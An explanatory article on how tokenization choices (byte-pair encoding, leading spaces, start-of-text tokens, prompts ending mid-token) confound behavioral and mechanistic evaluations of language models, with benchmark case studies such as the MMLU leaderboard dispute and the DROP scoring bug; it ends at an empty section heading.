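# Tokenization artifacts as confounds in behavioral and mechanistic evaluations of language models

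## How does text become tokens, and when does that bias a test?

A tokenization artifact is a change in a test result caused by how a program split up the text, rather than by the ability or internal property being tested. Before a language model such as GPT-4 or Llama processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens can be words with the space before them, word fragments, groups of digits, punctuation marks, or single bytes. Each token has a numeric ID, and the model receives only a sequence of these IDs, not letters or words. It also outputs IDs, which the tokenizer turns back into text.

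Behavioral evaluations measure what a model outputs, such as its accuracy on exam questions. Mechanistic evaluations examine the numbers a model computes internally and try to explain how it produced its output. Both depend on the conversion between text and tokens, which can change a result in ways that readers can't see in the printed text.

### Byte-pair encoding

Virtually all current large language models tokenize text with byte-pair encoding (BPE), according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026). BPE began in 1994 as a data compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle any others. BPE avoids this limit by building words from reusable pieces. In their toy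 example, the training words include "low" and "newer" but not "lower", and the tokenizer assembles "lower" from "low" and "er".

A tokenizer learns its vocabulary once, before anyone trains the model. Byte-pair encoding starts with sample text split into single characters, counts every pair of neighbors, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Hugging Face's course page *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* works through a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The most frequent pair is u+g, with 20 occurrences, so the first merge creates "ug". The second merge creates "un" from u+n (16 occurrences), and the third creates "hug" from "h" and "ug" (15).

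To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and replays the merges in the order it learned them. The word "bug", absent from the corpus, becomes b + ug. The program doesn't look for the longest match or for sensible parts of words, so some results look odd. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Thing", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into T + hing even though its vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing". This happens because the merge that forms "hing" comes earlier in the list than the one that forms "Th".

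Most tokenizers of this family now start from the 256 possible byte values instead of characters, so they can encode any string. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries consists of 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker (Hugging Face, *Tokenization algorithms*). Later vocabularies are larger, with about 130,000 entries for Llama 3 and 200,000 for GPT-4o. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) points out that developers usually train the tokenizer separately from the model and on less text. A vocabulary can therefore contain glitch tokens, which rarely appeared in the model's training data and make the model behave erratically.

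### Why words carry a leading space

Before any merging, a fixed pattern splits the text into pretokens, which are roughly words, numbers, punctuation marks and runs of whitespace. Merges cannot cross pretoken boundaries. The pattern splits before a space, so the space belongs to the word after it. Tokens can therefore begin with a space, but a word token never ends with one (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Are you going to finish that?*).

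Schmidt and colleagues describe the pattern that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Its rules for words allow one optional character, usually a space, before the letters. A rule for whitespace stops one character short of the next word, so if two spaces separate "a" from "b", the first is split off on its own and the second joins the "b". The rule for numbers takes up to three digits at a time from the left and does not allow a leading space, so "1234567" becomes 123, 456 and 7, while " 12" becomes a lone space followed by 12.

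A word in the middle of a sentence is usually encoded as a token that includes the preceding space, so it has a different ID from the same word at the start of a line. The IDs don't show that both tokens spell the same word, so the model has to learn the connection from its training text.

A course notebook from UNC Charlotte shows what the GPT-4 tokenizer does with the sentence "soooo much rrrracing in Kannapolis this Summer!" Here a dot stands for a space and a bar for a token boundary:

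`so | ooo | ·much | ·r | rr | r | acing | ·in | ·Kann | apolis | ·this | ·Summer | !`

Seven words and an exclamation mark become 13 tokens. The ordinary words are one token each, space included. The town's name takes two, and the playful spelling of "racing" takes four, none of which is "racing". The model receives only the token IDs, which begin 708, 39721, 1790 in the UNC Charlotte handout.

Some tokenizers allow a token to span several words. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) lifted the within-word restriction partway through the tokenizer's training, so that common phrases could become single tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model whose tokenizer also allows such tokens.

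### Canonical tokenization and special tokens

Many token sequences decode to the same text. Llama 2's tokenizer encodes "Tokens" as Tok + ens, but Tok + en + s spells the same word, and so do 50 other sequences. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted these, and found more than 10^267 ways to tokenize the abstract of their paper, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* The tokenizer returns only one of the possible sequences for a text, called the canonical tokenization.

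Vieira and colleagues define canonical tokenization with two functions, an encoder that turns a string into tokens and a decoder that turns tokens into a string. Encoding a string and then decoding the result always gives the string back. Decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result can give a different sequence, and the original is canonical only if the two match. Evaluators can run this check on any sequence they have built by hand. The check matters because training text goes through the encoder, so models are trained only on canonical sequences unless their developers deliberately randomized how the text was split into tokens.

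Special tokens are vocabulary entries that developers add by hand, usually as control marks rather than pieces of ordinary text. They typically bypass the normal splitting. Meta's *Llama 3.1* prompt guide lists a marker for the start of the text, a pair of markers that enclose the name of a speaker's role (system, user, assistant or tool), and a marker for the end of a turn. A chat template combines a list of messages and these markers into one long sequence. A chat model continues this sequence of tokens, like any other language model.

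Chat templates differ even between models built on the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two such models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. They mark the speakers differently, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong marks. A less obvious mistake is duplicating the start-of-text marker, which happens when the template supplies one and the tokenizer automatically adds another. *Chat templates* in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation presents the template as an option that users of this evaluation software switch on, so two teams can put the same questions to the same model and feed it different tokens.

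### From tokens to probabilities

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into next-token probabilities, which add up to one. To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

The same numbers give the probability of a whole sequence. By the chain rule of probability, it is the product of the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

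P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of a complete text also includes the probability that the text ends at that point. To score a candidate answer, an evaluator takes the prompt as given and multiplies the probabilities of only the answer's tokens. If the answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.4. In practice, evaluators add logarithms instead of multiplying, so the method is called log-probability scoring. Evaluators using this method score a model on the probabilities it assigns to candidate answers, without letting it write freely.

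The product of the token probabilities is the probability of one token sequence, not of the string. A model also assigns some probability, usually tiny, to noncanonical sequences, so the string's true probability is the sum over every sequence that decodes to it. Geh and colleagues proved that computing this sum exactly is intractable in general. Evaluators commonly use only the canonical sequence, and Geh and colleagues' estimates for three models suggest that this is usually harmless, since the canonical sequence had nearly all of the probability. Unusual words can be exceptions. For the string "Hypnopaturist", the canonical split Hyp + nop + atu + rist had only 0.0004 of the string's total probability, while Hyp + no + patu + rist had 0.9948. Scoring only the canonical split would underestimate the string's probability by a factor of about 2,500.

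*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains that each token ID selects a row in a table of trained numbers, and that this row, a vector, enters the network. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, using information from that position and, in the models discussed here, the positions before it. The intermediate vectors are called activations, and researchers identify an activation by its layer and token position. After the last layer, the vector at a given position determines the probabilities for the next token. Because each position corresponds to a token rather than a word, "Kannapolis" occupies two positions under the split shown above, and a researcher looking for the model's representation of the town has to choose one or combine them.

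### When the split becomes a confound

A confound is a factor that affects an experiment's result while the experimenter attributes that result to something else. How a text is split into tokens always has some influence on a model's output, but it is a confound only when the result depends on the split and the evaluator attributes it to the model's knowledge, reasoning or internal structure.

The most direct check is to hold the string fixed and change only the split. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares the canonical, a random and a character-by-character tokenization of identical text, so any difference in the output must come from the segmentation. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran such a comparison on 20 benchmarks. With random splits, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct kept on average 93.4% of its normal performance,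 Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B Instruct 73.1%. Chat models can evidently keep most of their performance under random splits, but these three differ enough that an evaluator has to measure the effect for the model at hand.

Tokenization can confound a test in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

**An evaluator can score the wrong token** even when the model favors the right answer. Many multiple-choice tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the next-token probabilities of the option letters. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1, where the letter D is token 35 without a leading space and token 423 with one. The canonical tokenization of "Answer: D" ends in token 423. An evaluator who adds a space to the end of the prompt and scores token 35 is measuring the probability of a different token sequence, although the text looks the same. Published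 evaluations use both conventions, and the choice can shift accuracy by as much as 11%. Options labeled with digits avoid the problem because the tokenizer never joins a space to a digit, so both conventions score the same token. Mechanistic studies can make a similar mistake by taking an activation from the wrong position, such as the first token of a name that the model can identify only at the last token.

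A tokenizer can shape what a model learns in a way that makes it really fail a test, but for a different reason than the test's name suggests. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0, and the groups do not line up with thousands and millions. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as 1, 000 and 000, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on addition and subtraction of ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% with no retraining. The lower figure is accurate for users who get the default split, but it understates how well the model can add.

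Letter counting gives a weaker result. When the researchers gave every letter its own token, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, so more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong. Tokens that hide individual letters may cause some of the errors, but the experiment does not show that they cause all of them. It also does not show how the model would have done if it had been trained with a different tokenizer, because it had seen nothing like these splits in training.

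Changing the scoring rule cannot remove a difference that the tokenizer caused during training, and measuring that difference requires training a second model. Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models with the same vocabulary size and training compute, changing only the tokenizer's learning algorithm. The average score over 30 tasks was 39.8% with ordinary BPE and 43.8% with their method, and most of those tasks had nothing to do with spelling or digits.

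Some quantities are measured in tokens or per token, but the amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. Liu and colleagues report that "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with their BPE tokenizer and 7 with SuperBPE. Suppose two models, one with each tokenizer, predict this sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 26 bits. The loss per token is 2.0 bits for the BPE model and 3.7 for the SuperBPE model, which looks far worse only because its loss is divided by fewer tokens. Dividing by the sentence's 40 bytes instead gives 0.65 bits per byte for both.

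Input length limits set in tokens have the same defect. At the rates in this example, 1,000 tokens hold about 3,100 bytes of text with one tokenizer and 5,700 with the other, and Liu and colleagues matched their models' context in bytes for this reason. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token, but only for English, and notes that the count varies by model. Converting to bytes makes the units equal but does not remove the tokenizer's effect on what the model learned, so a comparison on text full of long numbers could still make an effect of digit grouping look like a difference in mathematical ability.

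## How can one space or one special token change a benchmark score?

Changing which token stands for an answer letter usually moves a multiple-choice score by a point or two, but the shift can exceed eleven points. Leaving out the special token that marks the start of a text can lower a score far more. Some well-known scoring errors that look like tokenization problems had other causes in the evaluation software.

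### The space before the answer letter

In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense measured the effect of the space by comparing the two conventions described earlier for prompts that end in "Answer:". Under the bare-letter convention, the prompt ends in a space and the evaluator scores the letters without one. Under the leading-space convention, the prompt ends at the colon and the evaluator scores tokens that contain the space and the letter. For chat models, they began the assistant's reply with "Answer:", so the letter was still the next token.

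One reason to use the bare letters is that the same tokens label the options earlier in the prompt, which might make it easier for the model to connect the answer to the list. A reason to use the leading-space letters is that they belong to the canonical tokenization, so they match the way such text looks in training. The researchers found that even Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation software, handled the space differently from one dataset to another.

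They tested 15 models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They used McNemar's test to decide whether a difference in accuracy was significant. The test considers only the questions a model gets right under one convention and wrong under the other. If the convention made no difference, the model should get about half of these questions right under each convention.

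The researchers also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A bin in which the model is 80% confident on average but only 70% accurate has an error of 10 points. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. Six of the 15 models show the range of results on MMLU:

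| Model | Accuracy, bare letter (%) | Accuracy, leading space (%) | Gain (points) | ECE, bare letter | ECE, leading space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.46 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 1.70 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.31 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| GPT Neo 2.7B | 23.65 | 24.39 | 0.74 | 12.00 | 4.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 0.29 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
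| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 0.11 | 1.40 | 0.51 |

All 15 models were more accurate with the leading-space letters, by about one point on average, and the difference was significant for all but Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B. A significant gain doesn't always mean that the test measured knowledge better, since GPT Neo's gain was significant even though both of its scores were below the 25% expected from random guessing. Calibration improved for 12 models, significantly for ten. Gemma 3 4B's calibration error fell by a factor of four, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's rose by about a point.

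The choice of convention also changes which model ranks first. With bare letters, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads Qwen 2.5 72B by 0.38 points (82.31 to 81.93). With leading-space letters, Qwen leads by 0.64 points (83.24 to 82.60). The swing of 1.02 points corresponds to about 143 questions. Both leads are small, since sampling error alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the study's significance tests compare the two conventions within each model, not one model with another. The reversal therefore does not establish which model knows more, but it does show that the top model on a leaderboard can change because of a choice that readers cannot see.

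The same pattern held on five other datasets, ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA. The leading-space letters gave higher accuracy in 74 of the 75 combinations of model and dataset, and the remaining one was a tie. In the paper's full results, the largest gap was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 63.3% to 75.0%. The paper's text places this gap on HellaSwag, but the full results show that accuracy there rose only from 76.7% to 78.0%. Other large gaps include 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 70B on TruthfulQA and 9.6 points for Gemma 3 4B on HellaSwag.

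### When the gap shrinks or disappears

The researchers varied the prompt format for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see how much the effect depended on it. When they labeled the options 1 to 4, accuracy was 62.21% under both conventions. The two scores must be equal because a digit never shares a token with the space before it.

The likely explanation for the gap is that a lone space followed by a bare letter is an unusual sequence for the model, a problem that also affects other prompts with a trailing space. Matching the answer token to the option list didn't explain the gap. When the researchers put a space before each letter in the list, the list contained the same leading-space tokens as the answer. If matching mattered most, the advantage of the leading-space convention should have grown, but it fell from 2.46 to 1.36 points.

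Five worked examples in the prompt reduced the gain only slightly, to 1.88 points. The examples used the same convention as the final answer, so the model had seen the format five times and still did worse with bare letters. The gain also persisted across five random orders of the options and in five languages other than English, reaching 4.3 points in Chinese. It was larger than the effect of reordering or relabeling the options, but smaller than the effect of moving the options ahead of the question, which lowered the score by about 16 to 17 points.

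With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, accuracy was 69.64% with bare letters and 70.11% with leading-space letters, a difference that was not significant. The researchers suggest that the label is easier to extract after the reasoning. By then, the text usually points to one option, so that option's letter is much more probable than the others and a small shift in the probabilities rarely changes the answer. The shift still affects confidence, and calibration error fell significantly with the leading space, from 6.36 to 3.75.

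The study covers only open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters, because the method needs the probability of every option letter and companies that sell access to closed models don't provide them all. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how much the space would matter for the largest current models. The researchers recommend using the leading-space letters throughout and ranking models only on those scores.

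### The 2023 dispute over MMLU scores

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that ran the same MMLU questions. Their prompts differed in small ways, such as whether the word "Question:" came before the question, but they also scored the answers differently:

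- The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities of the four answer letters.
- HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, had the model generate an answer. If the model's most probable next token was some other word, it got no credit, even if it ranked the correct letter above the other three.
- The lm-evaluation-harness, developed by the research group EleutherAI and used by the leaderboard, compared the probabilities of complete answers, including both the letter and the text of the option.

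LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the harness. Falcon-40B scored 55.8%, 57.1% and 52.7%, so it trailed LLaMA-65B with the original code and HELM but led with the harness. Compared with the original code, the harness lowered both models' scores but raised GPT-NeoX-20B's from 26.2% to 33.3%.

Most of this difference came from different scoring rules. Choosing among four letters is a different task from choosing among four complete answers, even for a model that reads whole words. The tokenizer affects the second task because complete answers contain several tokens, so evaluators have to choose how to adjust for length.

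The harness also had a tokenization fault. In the leaderboard discussion *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that an older version encoded the prompt and the answer incorrectly for LLaMA models, and that a later version would raise their scores by about five points on average. The same user credited this fix with raising LLaMA-65B to 63.7%. Hugging Face obtained almost the same score by running the original code with its different scoring rule, so the tokenization fix cannot explain the whole increase. EleutherAI's developers changed the harness's MMLU scoring at about the same time, and nobody in the discussion measured the two changes separately, so the five-point figure is best treated as a user's estimate. Hugging Face later updated the leaderboard with scores from the corrected harness.

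### Whitespace errors outside the tokenizer

Later in 2023, Hugging Face added DROP, a benchmark in which models read a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP traced the low scores to the program that graded the models' output.

In one example, the correct answer was 10, and the model wrote "10" followed by two line breaks and the start of another passage. The grading program split the text at spaces but not at line breaks, so it treated "10", the line breaks and the next word as a single item. It converted the correct answer to "10.0" but left this item unchanged because it could not read it as a number. A later step separated the model's "10" from the next word, but "10" and "10.0" are different strings, so the model got no credit for a correct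 answer.

A second error came from the stopping rule. The harness ended each answer at the first period, so a model writing 12.25 was cut off at 12. None of the models examined got any decimal answer right. The rule also lowered the scores of models that answered correctly and then imitated the prompt's format by starting another passage, because their answers included the extra words up to the first period.

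Hugging Face recalculated the scores by cutting each answer at the first line break, and the new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks. But this could not restore decimals that had already been cut off. Getting correct scores would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

The grader worked on decoded text, and it would have made the same mistakes with a model that wrote one character at a time. The DROP scores are therefore evidence of a scoring bug, not of a tokenization artifact. The same is true of other large corrections. According to EleutherAI's *Releases*, changes to the prompts and answer parsing raised Orca 2's score from 0% to 42% on one set of reasoning tasks. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a re-evaluation of all 3,751 models submitted to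 the leaderboard, after the company found faults in how it checked mathematical answers.

A stray space can also be in the benchmark's own data. Kaitchup's *MMLU-Pro Has an Answer Leak (and It's Just Whitespace)* gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, in which the correct option begins with a space and the nine others do not, so a model could use the space as a clue. Changing the tokenizer would not fix this, because the fault is in the dataset.

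### Missing and doubled start-of-text tokens

Developers train many models with a start-of-text token, often called BOS (beginning of sequence). Evaluation software can omit this token without changing the visible prompt.

The best-known benchmark cases involve Google's Gemma models. A May 2024 proposal in EleutherAI's *Pull requests* would force the harness to include the start-of-text token when it ran Gemma through vLLM, a program for running models quickly. Later that year, in *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, the leaderboard user saishf pointed out that Gemma 2 9B ranked below Phi-3 Medium on MMLU-Pro, although the benchmark's own ranking put Gemma slightly ahead. Another user noticed a mathematics score of zero. Hugging Face's staff found that their copy of the harness lacked a recent patch that added the token for Gemma 2. They installed the patch, reran the tests, and said the missing token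 was most likely the cause.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters and varied how they used the beginning-of-sequence token. When the token had always come first in training, removing it at test time raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 1,900. When the model had been trained without the token, including or omitting it at test time changed the loss by only 0.01.

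The cause lies in the model's attention heads, which copy information from other token positions. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads learn to put most of their weight on the first position, whose contribution is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token, which leaves the activations almost unchanged. Without that token, the heads they examined spread their attention over ordinary words, and replacing "greatest" with "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare changed the model's activations much more than with the token in place.

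A model can perform well without the token if its developers also left it out of training. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) compares models trained with and without it. In the longer training runs, they scored 59.13% and 59.03% on HellaSwag, respectively, and their results on other benchmarks were also close. Open models differ in whether they were trained with the token, so an evaluator who applies one setting to all of them will put some at a disadvantage.

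Missing beginning-of-sequence (BOS) tokens have been a recurring problem in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on personal computers. In May 2023, its developer added the token to every chunk of text used to measure prediction error, then revised the published results (ggerganov, 2023, *llama : require first token to be BOS*). In April 2026, the developer had to turn the token on for Google's Gemma 4 (ggerganov, 2026, *convert : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4*).

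The opposite mistake is to include the BOS token twice, once from the chat template and once from the tokenizer, as a user reported in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*. Software can remove the duplicate, but only if it reads the right settings. The llama.cpp fix *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* addressed a mismatch that could prevent the removal. Evaluators can detect a missing or doubled token by printing the first few token IDs that the model receives.

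### The same token in interpretability tools

Researchers who study a model's internal states face the same choice, which may already be set in their software. According to the notes in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing activations, adds a start-of-text token by default. It does this even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. A benchmark program that leaves the token out would run the same model on a different input, so an explanation of the model's behavior in one program may not hold in the other.

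The default can also make researchers read an activation at the wrong position. In the GPT-4 split shown earlier, "Kannapolis" takes two tokens when it follows a space. If researchers tokenize the name separately with the default on, the library adds the start-of-text token, and the count becomes three. If they use that count to find the end of the name in the full prompt, they will read the activation one position too late. TransformerLens advises users to turn the default off for fragments and warns that off-by-one errors usually come from this setting.

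The library also checks whether the tokenizer adds the token automatically, to avoid adding a second one. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*, some tokenizers, including Llama's, split the text differently depending on whether the user or the tokenizer adds the token.

### What current evaluation software does

Before it scores an answer, EleutherAI's harness now moves any spaces at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer, so that the tokenizer can join the space to the answer letter. This follows the convention that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend, but it does not make the harness's scores comparable with those from software that scores letters without a leading space.

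Whether a start-of-text token is added depends on the model and the settings. Evaluation code that Huawei (2024) adapted from the harness leaves special tokens out for ordinary language models unless the user turns them on. This default suits models trained without the token, but an evaluator has to override it for a model such as Gemma.

Many evaluators no longer compare letter probabilities. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes the newer practice of giving the model a question without examples and having it write the answer letter. The model can write either version of the letter, and a program reads the decoded text. Evaluators no longer have to choose between two answer tokens, but the result now depends on the program that extracts the answer, as it did with DROP.

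Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* found that popular evaluation programs still use different instructions, system messages and sampling settings for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Even so, the scores AI developers reported on this benchmark matched those from independent runs.

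## What happens when a prompt ends in the middle of a token?

The space before an answer letter is one case of a more general problem. When a prompt stops partway through a token that the model would normally use, the model assigns a very low probability to the text that should come next. Xu and colleagues call this the partial token problem, and other researchers call it the prompt boundary problem. In a test where models only had to copy text, the problem cut accuracy from 85% or more to about 27% or less. It often affects prompts in Chinese, German and programming languages, but not most English prompts.

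### Why the right letter becomes improbable

Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B a prompt ending in "natural language processin", where the obvious continuation is "g". The tokenizer splits the unfinished word into " process" and "in", but it encodes the complete word as the single token " processing". The model was therefore trained on " processing" but never on the sequence " process", "in", "g", which the tokenizer cannot produce. The split is thus evidence that the next letter is not "g", and the model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002.

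The same effect appears in the probability of the whole string, which is 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ with the canonical tokenization and 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ with the split that the prompt forces. The second is about 30 million times lower, though the text is identical. The gap arises because, after "natural language", the model gives " processing" a probability of 0.788 but gives " process" followed by "in" only 0.0000135, and then gives "g" 0.002.

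Only the second step affects someone who supplies the prompt, because the model takes the prompt as given. The first step matters to an evaluator who scores a string that ends inside a token. By this calculation, " processin" is 58,000 times less probable than " processing". That is impossible for text, because any text that begins with " processing" also begins with " processin".

A toy example from Liu and colleagues shows that better training would not help. A model trains on the strings AA, AB and BB in equal proportions, and its tokenizer encodes AB as one token, so the token B never follows the token A in training. If the model has learned this data perfectly, it will give B a probability of zero after the prompt A, even though half of the strings that begin with A continue with B.

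A longer prompt can make the right answer less likely. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 1B the prompt "Hello wor", and the model assigned "ld" a probability of 0.0005. With only "Hello" as the prompt, it assigned " world" a probability of 0.03, 60 times as high. When the model continued the longer prompt with its most probable token at each step, it wrote "l" and then a comma, producing "Hello worl,".

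### Which prompts are at risk

A space shares a token with the word after it, so an English prompt that ends in a complete word with no trailing space also ends at a token boundary. This is why the common advice is not to end a prompt with a space.

Chat formats give a different protection by placing special tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, so no ordinary token could have spanned the two. But an evaluator who writes the first words of the reply, or uses software that forces the output into a fixed format, creates a new boundary inside the reply that these special tokens don't protect. Tokenizers with multi-word tokens would also weaken the protection for English. If "by the way" is one token, a prompt that ends in "by the" stops in the middle of it.

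Chinese has no spaces between words, German joins words into compounds, and code runs punctuation marks together. Xu and colleagues measured how often a boundary between words, or the end of a punctuation mark in code, fell inside a token. They compared seven tokenizers on 1,000 Wikipedia entries for each language and 200 code snippets for each of six programming languages.

In Chinese, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token. A larger Chinese vocabulary did not prevent this. Llama 3 has 4,301 Chinese tokens and Tencent's Hunyuan has 45,131, but both had rates near 25%. In code, the rate was 50% to 68% for six of the tokenizers and 16% to 33% for Gemma's. These figures exclude completions requested in the middle of a name, which are common in code editors.

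The German rates were 3% to 8% for five tokenizers but about 37% for Hunyuan and 38% for Llama 3. The two high figures are hard to reconcile with the next experiment, in which the same German sentences yielded similar numbers of misaligned boundaries for Llama 3.1 (513) and Qwen3 (493), even though Qwen3's measured rate was only 6.5%. The lower range is probably the better guide.

### The repeat-after-me test

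To measure the damage, Xu and colleagues needed prompts with only one right continuation, so they asked each model to repeat a text word for word and supplied the first part of the repetition. The texts were sentences from FLORES, a translation dataset, and 300 Python exercises from the MBPP dataset. Every place where a word or punctuation mark ended inside a token became a test case.

Each case had two versions of the prompt. One ended at a word boundary in the middle of a token, and the other ended slightly earlier, where that token began. One German sentence describes a path with "Steinstufen" (stone steps). When the prompt stopped after "Stein", Qwen3 32B continued with "platten" (slabs), even though the complete sentence appeared earlier in the context. When the prompt stopped after "Ste", the model correctly wrote "instufen".

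| Text | Model | Accuracy, prompt ends at token boundary (%) | Accuracy, prompt ends inside token (%) | Correct next token becomes less probable by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen3 32B | 93.9 | 15.4 | 1,800 |
| Chinese | Hunyuan 4B | 94.0 | 16.4 | 1,100 |
| German | Qwen3 32B | 89.5 | 16.4 | 740 |
| German | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4 | 27.1 | 65 |
| German | OLMo 2 7B | 85.2 | 22.4 | 38 |
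| German | Gemma 3 4B | 96.6 | 17.8 | 480 |
| German | Mistral Nemo | 89.0 | 17.8 | 63 |
| Code | Qwen3 32B | 88.5 | 5.1 | 1,900 |
| Code | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2 | 5.2 | 930 |
| Code | OLMo 2 7B | 99.3 | 6.7 | 940 |
| Code | Gemma 3 4B | 99.6 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Code | Mistral Nemo | 99.8 | 5.0 | 1,000 |

The last column converts the paper's average differences in log-probability, assuming natural logarithms. The paper reports losses of up to four orders of magnitude, but on this assumption only a separate translation test reached that level, where the loss was a factor of about 15,000 for Qwen3 32B in Chinese.

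Gemma's result on code shows why accuracy and probability can give different impressions. The probability of its correct tokens fell only tenfold, the smallest drop in the table, but its accuracy fell by 96 points, the largest drop. The test always took the model's most probable token, so even a modest loss of probability produced a wrong answer if it made another token the most probable.

Because the researchers chose only cases in which the boundaries don't match, the table shows how severe the failure is, not how often users encounter it. They also ran translation and code completion tests, which are closer to ordinary use but can have several acceptable answers. Accuracy on those tests fell by 31 to 71 points.

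### Why larger models do no better

Within each model family with several sizes, the larger models lost at least as much accuracy and probability as the smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly which token sequences the tokenizer produces, so after " process" and "in", a larger model would give "g" a lower probability.

The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but a measurement by Hayase and colleagues fits it. They blocked every next token that would have made the sequence noncanonical, meaning one the tokenizer never produces. This reduced prediction loss by 0.00029 nats per byte for OLMo 2 1B and 0.00021 for OLMo 2 7B, so the larger model had been giving less probability to noncanonical sequences. Giving them less probability improves predictions on ordinary text but worsens them when a prompt ends in the middle of a token.

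This is consistent with the finding that chat models can often understand text with unusual splits, because reading such text is a different task from continuing it.

### Backing off one token

Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023) described a simple remedy, token healing, in *The Art of Prompt Design*. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) sets it out in three steps. The software tokenizes the prompt, removes the last token, and has the model generate a new token that must begin with the removed text. For "Hello wor", it removes " wor" and asks for a token that starts with it, so the model can choose " world".

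Token healing fails when the missing token begins before the point to which the software backs up. In the "processin" example, it removes "in" but leaves " process", so the model cannot generate the single token " processing". It could generate "ing", but the tokenizer never produces " process" followed by "ing" either.

Removing more tokens from the end of a prompt does not always help. Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random points and asked OLMo 2 1B to predict the next character. Accuracy was 71.6% when the software removed one token, 76.3% with two and 75.4% with four. They suspect that the model often regenerates the removed text with a nonstandard split, which harms its next prediction.

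Token healing also requires control over which tokens the model may generate. The *Token healing* documentation for Guidance, a library for steering model output, lists support only for models run through llama.cpp or Hugging Face's Transformers. An evaluator who can access a model only through a company's text interface may be unable to use token healing.

### Sampling from every possible token

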